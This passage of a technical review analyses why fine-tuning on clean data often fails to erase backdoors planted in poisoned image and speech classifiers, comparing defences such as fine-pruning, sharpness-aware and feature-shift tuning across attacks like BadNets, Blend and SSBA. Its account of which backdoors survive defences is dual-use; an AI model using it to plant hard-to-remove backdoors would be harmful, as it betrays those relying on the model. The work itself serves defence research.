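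The other is that a norm combines the gradients of all of a neuron's weights, and each neuron in this layer has 512 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 weights. If the trigger's signal arrives through a few inputs that are silent on clean images, the weights on those inputs get no gradient, but the norm can still look ordinary. The measurement rules out a shortage of gradient for whole neurons in this layer, for one attack and one batch, but it doesn't show whether the weights that carry the trigger's signal are short of gradient, in this layer or earlier ones.

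### Which backdoors does fine-tuning remove?

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten attacks, again at a 10% poisoning rate and with 5% of the clean data. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, with the attacks ordered by how well fine-tuning worked. The last column shows results for their own method, a modified form of fine-tuning.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning |
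|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, each class shifts to the next | 91.9% / 74.4% | 91.1% / 1.2% | 92.1% / 1.3% | 91.9% / 1.0% |
| WaNet: image slightly warped | 92.8% / 98.9% | 93.1% / 1.3% | 92.9% / 0.7% | 92.9% / 1.0% |
| BadNets, one target class | 91.8% / 93.8% | 90.3% / 1.7% | 91.8% / 0.8% | 92.2% / 1.6% |
| Sinusoidal, correct labels | 84.5% / 97.9% | 90.5% / 5.7% | 90.8% / 7.1% | 91.2% / 0.8% |
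| Clean-label | 84.6% / 99.9% | 90.4% / 10.8% | 90.7% / 78.7% | 90.7% / 3.5% |
| Trojan: trigger tuned to excite chosen neurons | 93.5% / 100.0% | 92.6% / 35.5% | 92.2% / 67.7% | 92.8% / 4.1% |
| Input-aware | 94.0% / 98.4% | 93.0% / 65.9% | 94.1% / 11.0% | 93.8% / 1.1% |
| Blend | 93.4% / 97.7% | 92.5% / 82.2% | 92.6% / 8.3% | 92.4% / 4.9% |
| SSBA: different trigger for each image | 92.9% / 97.1% | 92.5% / 90.0% | 92.2% / 20.3% | 92.1% / 2.8% |
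| Low-frequency pattern | 93.0% / 99.1% | 92.4% / 93.9% | 92.1% / 21.3% | 91.1% / 3.8% |
| Average | 91.2% / 95.7% | 91.8% / 38.8% | 92.1% / 21.7% | 92.1% / 2.5% |

Fine-tuning nearly erased the first three backdoors but left the last two above 90%. The results for the clean-label and sinusoidal attacks fit the flat-clean-loss explanation particularly well. These attacks add triggers only to images of the target class and leave the labels unchanged. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so at a 10% poisoning rate every training image of the target class carried the trigger. The two networks were therefore never trained on that class without it, which probably explains their low clean accuracy of about 84.5%. This gave clean-data fine-tuning errors to correct, and clean accuracy rose by about 6 points while most of the backdoor disappeared.

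Results for the Input-aware attack support the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a network that started at 94.0% clean accuracy, and 65.9% of attacks still worked afterwards. Lin and colleagues used the same architecture, dataset and share of clean data, but their network started at 90.7%. Fine-tuning raised its clean accuracy to 93.1% and cut its attack success rate to 1.7%. A network with more left to learn should change more during fine-tuning, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

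The pattern has exceptions. Fine-tuning also erased WaNet and both BadNets backdoors from networks that were already about 92% accurate. Test accuracy is also only a rough guide to the loss on the fine-tuning data. A flat loss on clean data explains why the gradients are small, but not why small gradients are enough to break some backdoors and not others.

### What pruning contributed

Fine-pruning beat plain fine-tuning on average but did much worse on the clean-label and Trojan attacks and slightly worse on two others. For eight of the attacks, Zhu and colleagues also report results after pruning alone. Clean accuracy fell to between 75% and 85%, but the attacks still succeeded between 79% and 100% of the time. So pruning the quietest neurons in these networks damaged the normal task well before it removed the backdoor.

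That makes it puzzling that fine-pruning works against some backdoors that survive fine-tuning alone. With the Blend backdoor, pruning alone lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 81.3% and left the attack success rate at 99.3%. Fine-tuning the pruned network then lowered the attack success rate to 8.3%, compared with 82.2% after fine-tuning without pruning. The results for the low-frequency and SSBA backdoors are similar.

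A possible explanation is that the clean loss was flat before pruning. Pruning made the network worse at its normal task, which raised the clean loss and increased the gradients during fine-tuning. On this reading, pruning helped because it damaged the network, not because it removed the backdoor neurons. This might also explain why pruning made fine-tuning much more effective on the speech network in the original fine-pruning experiments, even though it supposedly removed only decoy neurons.

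Alternatively, a redundant backdoor can lose many of its neurons and still work nearly every time, so pruning may have weakened it without noticeably lowering the attack success rate. Neither explanation fits the clean-label result. Pruning reduced that network's clean accuracy to 75.4%, the lowest of the eight, but its backdoor survived pruning followed by fine-tuning much better than fine-tuning alone.

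### The sharpness-aware remedy

If fine-tuning fails because the clean loss is too flat, a defender could compute the gradient somewhere less flat. Sharpness-aware minimization does this. At each step it moves the weights by a small *ε* that raises the clean loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use,

*ε* = *r* · *w*² · ∇*L* ÷ ‖*w* · ∇*L*‖

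with the products taken weight by weight and *r* setting the overall size. Because *ε* grows with the square of the weight, a weight of 1 moves a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1 with the same gradient. They chose this form because neurons with large weight norms tended to have large trigger-activated changes in all ten attacks.

The average attack success rate fell to 2.5%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than before the defence. Gradients in the last convolutional layer now tended to be larger for neurons that the trigger affected more, whereas plain fine-tuning had shown no clear difference. Clean images can therefore produce strong gradients for the backdoor neurons in this layer once the loss is high enough.

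However, if a weight gets no gradient on clean images, its perturbation *ε* is zero, because the formula multiplies by ∇*L*. That weight can start to change only if perturbing other weights activates its neuron. The method worked against all ten attacks, which suggests that completely silent neurons were not the main obstacle, or that changes elsewhere in the network were enough to disable them.

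In six of eight attacks, pruning before sharpness-aware fine-tuning left a higher attack success rate than the fine-tuning alone. Some of the differences were tiny, but for the clean-label attack the rate was 33.8% instead of 3.5%. If dormant neurons were what fine-tuning couldn't reach, removing them first should have helped.

### Larger gradients, not smaller ones

Two further papers report that backdoors come with unusually large gradients on clean data. Lin and colleagues compared networks with and without a backdoor, and Zhou and colleagues compared types of neuron within a backdoored network.

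| | Zhu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | PreAct-ResNet18, images | PreAct-ResNet18, images | ResNet, speech |
| Comparison | Neurons sorted by trigger-activated change | Backdoored network against clean network | Four types of neuron |
| Gradients taken | On the first batch of fine-tuning | Over one epoch of clean unlearning | On 50 clean recordings |
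| Finding | All small, no clear difference | Larger in the backdoored network | Larger in backdoored and hybrid neurons on most recordings |

The first two findings are compatible, because a backdoored network can have larger gradients than a clean one even if they are spread evenly over its neurons. Gradient size also depends on the stage of training. At the starting weights, the gradients are the same size whether the loss is being raised or lowered, but they grow as unlearning raises the loss. Wu and Wang found that small weight perturbations cause more errors in backdoored networks than in clean ones, so the loss may rise faster in backdoored networks.

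Clean unlearning also comes close to a test of the two explanations, because it removes the flat clean loss while still using only clean images. A strictly dormant neuron would get no gradient however high the loss became. Yet the neurons that changed most under poison unlearning were also among those that changed most under clean unlearning. This favours flat clean loss over dormancy, but Lin's team took these measurements in the last convolutional layer, which has no ReLU of its own (they added one to record activations). Unlearning also changes a network so drastically that it may switch on neurons that had been silent.

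The speech result is harder to reconcile with the image result, which showed no clear difference, because both compare neurons within one backdoored network. Ranking neurons by trigger-activated change may pick out different ones than sorting them by loss. A single batch of images also gives noisy gradients, which could hide a modest difference.

A short calculation suggests why backdoor neurons might have the larger gradients. Training on poisoned data minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

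(1 − *ρ*) · *L*_clean + *ρ* · *L*_backdoor

where *L*_backdoor is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. If training reaches a minimum, and ignoring weight decay, the two gradients cancel for every weight:

∇*L*_clean = −(*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)) · ∇*L*_backdoor

A weight that affects only the normal task has no backdoor gradient, so its clean gradient must also be zero. The clean gradient of a strictly dormant neuron is zero too. Only weights that affect both tasks can have a nonzero clean gradient, which at a poisoning rate of 10% is one ninth the size of the backdoor gradient and points in the opposite direction. Shared neurons would then have the largest gradients on clean data and purely clean neurons would have small ones, as in the speech networks. The first step of clean-data fine-tuning would also weaken the backdoor, but only slightly if the network fits both tasks well.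 This argument assumes an exact minimum, which real training doesn't reach, so it is a conjecture about these networks, and none of the three papers tests it.

Zhou and colleagues repair speech networks by adding a penalty on the gradient norm to the fine-tuning loss. On the ten-word task, the average attack success rate on their ResNets fell from 91.7% to 9.7%, with clean accuracy at 90.4%. Their main comparison is with fine-pruning, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement plain fine-tuning would have achieved. Lin and colleagues use a similar penalty after resetting some of the most-changed weights to zero. Neither penalty would act directly on a neuron that stays silent on clean data.

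### The backdoor region

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, asked how far fine-tuning moves a network and whether going further would help. They took the weights before and after fine-tuning and drew a straight line through them:

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*_before + *t* · (*θ*_after − *θ*_before)

The network is the backdoored one at *t* = 0 and the fine-tuned one at *t* = 1, and at *t* = 2 every weight has changed by twice as much as fine-tuning changed it. They measured both losses along this line for four attacks on PreAct-ResNet18: BadNets, WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA. They fine-tuned on all the clean samples they had, to rule out a shortage of data as the cause.

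Between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, the clean loss fell steadily. The backdoor loss rose for BadNets but stayed low for most attacks, so their triggers still worked. The researchers call this zone, where both losses are low, the "backdoor region". Slightly beyond *t* = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate dropped, with little harm to the clean loss.

They explain this by assuming that the backdoor loss is at a minimum before fine-tuning, so that its slope there is zero and only its curvature matters. With *H* for the matrix of second derivatives and *d* for the total change in the weights,

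*L*_backdoor(*θ*(*t*)) − *L*_backdoor(*θ*_before) ≈ (*t*² ÷ 2) · *d*ᵀ*Hd*

Under this approximation, the rise at *t* = 2 is four times the rise at *t* = 1. A modest extra distance can therefore matter a great deal, but only if *d* has a component in a direction along which the backdoor loss curves upward.

Extending the line only enlarges changes that fine-tuning has already made, so a weight that fine-tuning left alone has the same value at *t* = 2 as at *t* = 0. The researchers don't discuss what this implies about dormancy. Since extending the line disabled the backdoors, fine-tuning must already have moved weights they depended on in a direction that weakens them, but not far enough to disable them. We would expect this if flat clean loss had kept fine-tuning from moving the weights further. The result doesn't rule out dormant neurons in the backdoor, because larger changes in earlier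 or later layers can disable a neuron whose own weights stay fixed.

Wei and colleagues' proposed remedy follows from the same result. It pushes the weights of one or a few layers as far as possible from their starting values, while penalising any clean loss above a set threshold. A constraint on the size of the weights stops the method from increasing this distance just by scaling them up or down.

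### The measurement that would decide

Dormancy and flat clean loss would lead to the same outcome in an ordinary fine-tuning run, because both would leave the backdoor neurons' weights nearly unchanged. They would do so by shrinking different factors of the gradient. A weight's gradient is the product of *δ*, which reflects the network's error, and the amount the class score would change if the weight did. Flat clean loss makes *δ* small, while dormancy makes the second factor small, and only for backdoor neurons.

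A test should therefore measure the gradient of the class scores with respect to every weight on clean images, because this gradient, unlike that of the loss, doesn't contain *δ*. If it is close to zero for the backdoor neurons and ordinary for the rest of their layer, they are short of gradient because they are dormant. If it is similar for both, the low loss is the cause. The comparison would have to cover every layer, particularly those where a ReLU follows the neuron. It would also have to identify backdoor neurons by the effect of removing them, singly and in groups, since a change in a neuron's activation under the trigger doesn't alone show that the backdoor needs it. Recording how often each neuron fires on clean images would then test whether the same backdoor neurons are silent.

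Researchers could confirm the result by raising the clean loss without touching the backdoor neurons, for example by resetting the final layer, and then fine-tuning on clean data. If flat clean loss had kept the backdoor neurons' weights from changing, those weights should now change along with the rest of the network's. The weights of strictly dormant neurons should not change unless changes in earlier layers activate those neurons.

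None of these papers reports either test. The sorted gradients of Zhu and colleagues are closest to the measurement. Neurons in the same layer receive the same errors on the same batch, which largely controls for *δ*. But the gradients cover only one layer, and the exact form of the dormancy argument doesn't apply there. Clean unlearning is closest to the experiment, but it changes the whole network at once.

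## Are shared or spread backdoors easier to erase?

Liu and colleagues expected fine-tuning to erase a backdoor in shared neurons, because clean inputs activate those neurons and so they receive gradient. But that gradient can change how the neurons respond to clean inputs without changing how they respond to the trigger. In the few relevant experiments, backdoors that rely on normal processing are more often harder to erase than easier. Spreading a backdoor over many neurons makes it harder to prune. Ordinary fine-tuning also tends to fail when triggered and clean inputs produce similar activations in the network, though more forceful versions often succeed.

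### Sharing, spreading and entanglement

When researchers call a backdoor hard to separate from normal behaviour, they can mean any of three properties.

| Property | What it describes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Whether the neurons that the backdoor needs also serve the normal task | Remove neurons and record the loss on clean and on triggered inputs |
| Spreading | How many neurons carry the backdoor | Compare trigger-activated change across neurons, or remove neurons in groups |
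| Entanglement | Whether triggered and clean inputs produce similar features, meaning similar outputs across a whole layer | Measure distances between features, or train a classifier to tell them apart |

A backdoor can have one of these properties without the others. In a layer of 512 neurons, a trigger that raises one neuron's output by 2.26 moves the features as far as a trigger that raises all 512 outputs by 0.1, because √(512 × 0.1²) ≈ 2.26. The two backdoors are equally entangled with clean inputs, but the first sits in a single neuron and the second is spread over the whole layer. That single neuron might be dormant on clean inputs, or the normal task might need it. Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack produced a backdoor that was shared but not spread. In the traffic-sign network, the backdoor and the normal task used the same 8 or so channels out of 256.

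### Why gradient need not mean erasure

Fine-tuning can change a shared neuron's weights, but not in every direction. Consider a neuron with input weights *w* = (1, 4), bias 0 and output weight *v* = 3. As in the earlier worked example, the second input is the trigger feature. A clean image gives the input (1, 0), so the neuron outputs 1. A triggered image gives (1, 1), so it outputs 5. The neuron is active on clean images, and the normal task may well depend on it.

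The gradient for *w* on a clean image is *δ* · *v* · *x* = 3*δ* · (1, 0) = (3*δ*, 0). Fine-tuning therefore changes the first weight at every step but never the second, however large the error *δ* is. The bias changes too, but it shifts the sum equally for clean and triggered images, so the trigger always adds 4 to the neuron's sum. If fine-tuning reduced the neuron's clean output to zero, this shared neuron would become dormant. Its weights and bias would stop changing, and its triggered output would still be about 4.

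The defender has a better chance with the output weight *v*. Its gradient on a clean image is *δ* · 1, so fine-tuning can lower *v* and weaken the backdoor. But the normal task also uses *v*, and fine-tuning lowers it only as far as the clean images require. Changes in other layers can also disable the trigger, just as they can with a dormant neuron.

The same reasoning holds for any layer. Each gradient for *w* is a multiple of the input *x*, so under plain gradient descent the total change in *w* is a weighted sum of the clean inputs that the layer has received. The set of all such sums is called the span of those inputs. If the trigger moves the layer's input in a direction perpendicular to the span, fine-tuning cannot change how the neuron responds to that movement. This remains true with momentum, which only adds up earlier gradients. Weight decay does change the response because it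 shrinks every weight, and Adam can change it because it rescales each weight's step separately.

In practice, exact protection of this kind is probably uncommon. The final layer of ResNet-18 has 512 inputs, so if the defender retrains only that layer on 50 clean images, at least 462 dimensions stay out of reach. With thousands of images, the clean inputs will usually vary at least a little in every direction. Fine-tuning can then correct the weights everywhere, but very slowly in directions where the clean inputs are small. For a linear model with squared loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along a principal direction of the data by

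1 − *η* · *s*²

where *η* is the learning rate and *s*² is the average squared size of the clean inputs in that direction. If *η* · *s*² is 0.1, the error halves in about 7 steps. In a direction where the clean inputs are a hundred times smaller, halving it takes about 69,000.

### Directions that clean data hardly uses

Theoretical work on poisoned training suggests that backdoors form most easily in such directions. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study triggers that add a fixed shift to every input. For a shift of a given size, the backdoor works best, and disturbs the normal task least, when the shift points in the direction where clean data thins out fastest. If clean data lies only in a subspace of the possible inputs, even a tiny shift out of that subspace can be enough for the backdoor to work.

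In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study linear models trained with squared loss on two clusters of normally distributed data. They prove that poisoning tilts these models furthest towards the trigger when the trigger lies in the direction in which clean data varies least. They explain that clean data provides little signal in that direction to counteract the poisoning. In a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the attack was also most effective when the trigger lay in low-variance directions, averaged over 25 runs.

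The extreme case is a direction in which clean data doesn't vary at all. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that if clean data has zero mean and zero variance along the direction of the poisoned example, the poisoned linear model gives the same outputs on clean data as a model trained without the poison. Similarly, changing the weight of 4 in the worked example to 0 wouldn't change the output on any clean input.

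Although these results aren't about fine-tuning, together with the span argument they imply that backdoors will often be hard to erase by fine-tuning, because the signal that was too weak to resist the backdoor during training is just as weak afterwards. The theory doesn't establish how far this applies to a sticker on a traffic sign, because clean photographs vary considerably in the pixels a sticker would cover, and the relevant directions in later layers depend on what the network has learned.

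### Orthogonality across the whole network

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, apply similar reasoning to all the weights at once. They approximate the network near its backdoored weights *θ*_b by a linear function of the weights:

*f*(*x*, *θ*) ≈ *f*(*x*, *θ*_b) + ∇*f*(*x*, *θ*_b) · (*θ* − *θ*_b)

If clean training moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to ∇*f* for a triggered input, the last term is zero and the output on that input stays the same. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. Their bound for the case where the directions are not exactly perpendicular is more informative. The mean squared change in the output on triggered inputs is at most

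(1 ÷ *n*_b) · ‖(*Φ*_cᵀ*Φ*_c)⁻¹‖² · ‖*r*_c‖² · ‖*Φ*_cᵀ*Φ*_b‖²

The columns of *Φ*_c and *Φ*_b are the gradients of the network's output for the clean and triggered examples, *r*_c lists the network's errors on the clean examples, and *n*_b is the number of triggered examples. The bound is small if the network already fits the clean data, which makes *r*_c small, or if the clean and triggered gradients barely overlap, which makes the last factor small. A backdoor can therefore survive because of either flat clean loss or low overlap. Dormant neurons and directions that clean data doesn't use both cause low overlap.

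Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a large overlap leads clean training to remove the backdoor. Their bound doesn't establish this, because it is only an upper limit on how much the output on triggered inputs can change. A large overlap allows a large change, but doesn't guarantee that the output will change at all or that any change will weaken the backdoor.

One of their experiments is hard to explain by flat clean loss alone. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets poison for 10 epochs, then for another 100 on only clean data. Accuracy rose from 73% to 91% during the clean stage, so the gradients cannot all have been small, yet the attack success rate was 100% both before and after that stage. Dormant neurons or perpendicular gradients could explain this. But the experiment tested only one attack on one network, and its result conflicts with that of Zhu and colleagues, who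 fine-tuned a similar network that was already 92% accurate and reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets backdoor to 1.7%.

Zhang and colleagues measured orthogonality as the angle between the average gradients for a batch of clean images and a batch of triggered ones. They argue that a large angle makes backdoor neurons easier to isolate. By this account, orthogonality should protect a backdoor from clean training but expose it to pruning. The table compares the angle with the attack success rate after three defences on CIFAR-10. The defence NAD copies clean attention patterns from a teacher network into the backdoored one.

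| Attack | Angle | Fine-pruning | NAD | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79° | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| LIRA | 73° | 60.4% | 100.0% | 21.7% |
| Blend | 73° | 5.9% | 2.2% | 14.1% |
| Sinusoidal | 72° | 79.1% | 96.5% | 0.9% |
| WaNet | 65° | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| DFST | 64° | 0.1% | 4.5% | 16.5% |
| Instagram filter | 62° | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Reflection | 61° | 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.3% |
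| Composite | 43° | 91.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% |

The two backdoors with the smallest angles resisted all three defences. The Composite attack's trigger combines ordinary image features, so it is not surprising that its gradient overlaps most with the clean one. But the angle is a poor predictor of survival in the rest of the table. WaNet, DFST and the Instagram filter have angles within five degrees of Reflection's, and the defences largely removed them. LIRA and the sinusoidal backdoor have angles above 70° and survived two of the three defences.

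The angles are also further from 90° than "orthogonal" suggests. The researchers count about 70° as orthogonal, but its cosine is 0.34, while two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would have a cosine very close to zero. If the triggered images carry the attacker's label in this calculation, an angle below 90° means that a small step on clean data slightly strengthens the backdoor. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the clean and triggered gradients would have to cancel, so such a step would weaken the backdoor instead.

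Another experiment by the same team came closer to testing shared neurons. They trained backdoors whose trigger works only on images of one class. The network has to recognise the class as well as the trigger, so the backdoor presumably relies on neurons that the normal task also uses, although the experiment doesn't identify them. The angle between the gradients fell to around 50°. With a patch trigger, fine-pruning left attack success rates of 7%, 50% and 9% for three pairs of victim and target classes, compared with about 1% for a patch that works on every class. NAD left 12%, 43% and 12%, compared with at most 2.5%. With the Blend and WaNet triggers, the rates were also higher for every class pair.

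These results are evidence against the idea that sharing makes a backdoor easier to erase. In the original fine-pruning experiments on a speech network, fine-tuning also left a slightly higher attack success rate for the shared-neuron backdoor than for the ordinary one. The traffic-sign network remains the main example in favor of the idea, but its two versions differed in how much they still had to learn. Sharing lets fine-tuning change a neuron, but whether this removes the backdoor depends on whether fitting the clean images requires changing how the neuron responds to the trigger.

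### Low poisoning rates and entangled features

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) attribute the failures of fine-tuning to entangled features. They planted four backdoors in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They then compared ordinary fine-tuning with linear probing, which retrains only the final layer and freezes the rest of the network (the feature extractor).

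Both methods worked at poisoning rates of 10% or more, and also at 5% for the clean-label attack. Linear probing brought the attack success rate below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At lower poisoning rates, both methods mostly failed. The researchers then tried two variants that start by replacing the final layer with a new, random one. They trained the whole network in one variant, and in the other they kept the random layer fixed and trained only the feature extractor. The table gives attack success rates, with average clean accuracy in the last row.

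| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | New final layer, train everything | New final layer, train only the extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 16.7% | 3.2% |
| BadNets, 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 79.3% | 7.4% |
| Blend, 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 61.2% | 8.5% |
| Blend, 0.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 76.0% | 49.8% | 6.5% |
| SSBA, 1% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
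| SSBA, 0.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% | 12.7% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Clean-label, 1% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 94.8% | 89.9% | 65.0% |
| Clean-label, 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100.0% | 96.2% | 22.2% |
| Average | 89.9% | 90.9% | 74.4% | 52.6% | 15.1% |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.7% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.8% |

Min and colleagues explain the pattern by where triggered images lie in the network's feature space. Triggered images form their own cluster when the poisoning rate is high, but lie among clean images of the target class when it is low. In the low-rate case, a new final layer that classifies those clean images correctly will also give triggered images the target label. Only a change in the feature extractor can separate the two groups, and a fixed random final layer forces the extractor to change.

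A short calculation supports part of this. Suppose the defender takes one step on a clean image *x* and changes only the final layer. Ignoring biases, the target class's score on a triggered image *x*′ changes by

−*η* · *δ* · (*h*(*x*) · *h*(*x*′))

where *h* stands for the features. Take two classes, with clean features of (0, 2) for the target class and (2, 0) for the other, and a triggered image with features (0.5, 2). A step on a target-class image with *δ* = −0.01 raises the triggered image's target score by 0.04*η*. A step on an image of the other class with *δ* = 0.01 lowers it by only 0.01*η*. If triggered images look like the target class to the final layer, clean training on that class reinforces the backdoor.

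But separation isn't enough for linear probing to work. If triggered images differed from clean ones only in a third feature that is always zero on clean images, then by the span argument linear probing could never change that feature's weight. Linear probing did work at high poisoning rates, so unless weight decay removed the backdoor, the separate cluster must have differed from clean images at least partly in directions that clean images also use. The backdoors that linear probing removes most easily are therefore at least partly separate from the target class and lie at least partly in directions that clean images use.

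### How good is the evidence for entanglement?

The evidence that features are more entangled at low poisoning rates comes from t-SNE plots of one attack, Blend, at rates of 10% and 1%. t-SNE plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it doesn't preserve distances. Two groups that overlap in the plot can be easy to separate in the original 512 dimensions. A better test would train a linear classifier to distinguish triggered images from clean target-class images by their features and report its accuracy at each poisoning rate.

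A higher poisoning rate also makes clean fine-tuning data much more different from the data the network was trained on. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and a 10% rate means 5,000 poisoned images. If the attack relabels images from other classes, about half of the images labelled as the target class then carry the trigger. At a 1% rate, fewer than one in ten do. Batch normalization adds to this effect. In the earlier example, the trigger-sensitive neuron's stored mean was 0.4 at a 10% rate. At 1% it would be 0.04, so switching to clean images would shift it much less.

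Flat clean loss can also explain why the random final layer works. A random layer classifies clean images at about chance level, which raises the clean loss and enlarges the gradients throughout the extractor. If the final layer is also trained, it can quickly adapt to the old features and lower the loss before the extractor has changed much. Flat clean loss therefore predicts the same order as entanglement, with the fixed random layer working best. The experiment comes close to the proposed test of resetting the final layer and watching the backdoor neurons, but attack success rates alone don't show whether those neurons' own weights changed.

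Training only the extractor does not work on every dataset. On German traffic signs, it left an average attack success rate of 43.9% across sixteen combinations of attack and poisoning rate. For the Blend attack at a 5% poisoning rate, the success rate was still 96.1%.

Other papers don't find the same dividing line at 10%. Zhu and colleagues poisoned exactly 10% of CIFAR-10, and after fine-tuning the attack success rate was still 82.2% for Blend and 90.0% for SSBA. Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% for three triggers. Fine-pruning and NAD reduced the attack success rate below 6% in every case, and the angle between clean and backdoor gradients hardly changed with the poisoning rate. Neither paper repeated the experiment exactly, since one used a different version of ResNet-18 and the other different defences, but the poisoning rate alone evidently doesn't determine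 whether a backdoor can be erased.

### Pushing the features apart

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose, feature shift tuning, tries to move the extractor without giving up the accuracy that a fixed random layer costs. It starts with a new random final layer and trains the whole network to minimise

*L* + *α* · ⟨*w*, *w*_old⟩, with ‖*w*‖ = ‖*w*_old‖

*L* is the usual loss on clean images, *w* the weights of the new final layer, and *w*_old those of the backdoored one. The angle brackets denote the inner product. The penalty pushes *w* away from *w*_old. Because the constraint fixes the length of *w*, the penalty depends only on the angle between the old and new weights. The features then have to shift to fit the new weights.

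Over nineteen combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 87.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. The average success rate was also below 1% on German traffic signs and on Tiny ImageNet. One of the attacks, Adaptive-Blend, is designed to keep triggered and clean features close together, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.0% to 1.4%. So a backdoor with entangled features is not necessarily hard to erase if the defender makes the extractor change.

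Feature shift tuning did much worse against one attack in an independent test. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a ResNet-18 with a Blend backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Min and colleagues had reported a 3.1% success rate for the same attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. The later test used 500 clean images, half as many as the original, but the original paper reports that the method works even with 50. On Adaptive-Blend, the two papers agree closely, with a 1.2% attack success rate in the later test.

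### Backdoors with a few prominent neurons

Spreading a backdoor across many neurons most clearly helps it survive pruning. Suppose the trigger has to add at least 4 to the target class's score to work. If one neuron adds 10, the defender needs to prune only that neuron. If a hundred neurons add 0.1 each, the defender has to find and prune 61 of them, and none stands out. Fine-tuning can adjust all hundred at once without identifying them. In the formula for the final layer, its effect on the backdoor depends on the overlap between clean and triggered features, regardless of how many neurons produce that overlap.

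To measure how concentrated common backdoors are, Xu and colleagues computed the trigger-activated change of 512 neurons in ResNet-18 networks. A few neurons had much higher values than the rest, a pattern missing from networks without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues then tested twelve attacks against a range of defences. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for seven of the attacks, with a 5% poisoning rate for those that poison data.

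| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Fine-tuning | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 44.0% | 2.8% |
| Blend | 100% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 1.7% |
| Clean-label | 100% | 93.6% | 24.4% | 88.5% | 1.9% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 99.7% | 95.5% | 67.7% | 98.7% | 22.4% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Input-aware | 97.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
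| DFBA: written directly into the weights | 100% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 10.1% | 5.2% |

Having a few prominent neurons did not make a backdoor easy to remove by plain fine-tuning. Of the twelve attacks, six fell to a success rate of about 10% or less, five stayed above 68%, and BadNets ended at 44%. Methods that act on unusual neurons or weights did better. Adversarial neuron pruning left seven attacks below 4%, and sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which perturbs large weights most, left ten below 6%.

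DFBA, the backdoor of Cao and colleagues, uses a single neuron in each layer before the last. Fine-tuning should leave those neurons unchanged as long as no clean image activates them. Yet plain fine-tuning reduced its attack success rate to 10.1%. The backdoor may have been gone entirely, since a tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to the target class anyway. Either some clean images activated the neurons, or changes in the final layer cancelled their effect. DFBA is neither shared nor spread, and it comes as close as any backdoor to the strict definition of dormancy, but it was among the easier ones to erase.

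At the other extreme, backdoors without prominent neurons withstood both pruning and fine-tuning, and still worked on more than three-quarters of triggered CIFAR-10 images after each of the nine defences tested. This is the best available evidence that spreading a backdoor across more neurons makes it harder to erase, but it doesn't show that the number of neurons is the cause. These backdoors also lack the unusually large weights that several of the defences act on, and their triggers may move the features in directions the model already uses to classify clean images as the target class.

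## How much depends on the learning rate, the data and the optimiser?

Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor often depends on its settings, which can range from a few passes over 500 images at a low learning rate to a hundred passes over the whole training set at a high one. Raising the learning rate removes many backdoors that survive at lower rates, but it usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The argument that a dormant neuron keeps its weights assumes plain gradient descent, and weight decay and the Adam optimiser both change the weight updates in ways that can be calculated.

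### A higher learning rate

In their main experiment on adversarial neuron pruning, Wu and Wang also ran plain fine-tuning at two learning rates on the same 500 clean images. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate.

| Attack | No defence | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.7% / 100% | 90.5% / 11.7% | 87.2% / 3.0% |
| Blend | 94.8% / 100% | 92.1% / 47.2% | 89.0% / 10.2% |
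| Input-aware, one target class | 93.9% / 98.5% | 88.7% / 1.0% | 84.9% / 1.7% |
| Input-aware, each class shifts | 94.1% / 92.9% | 89.1% / 1.4% | 83.8% / 1.8% |
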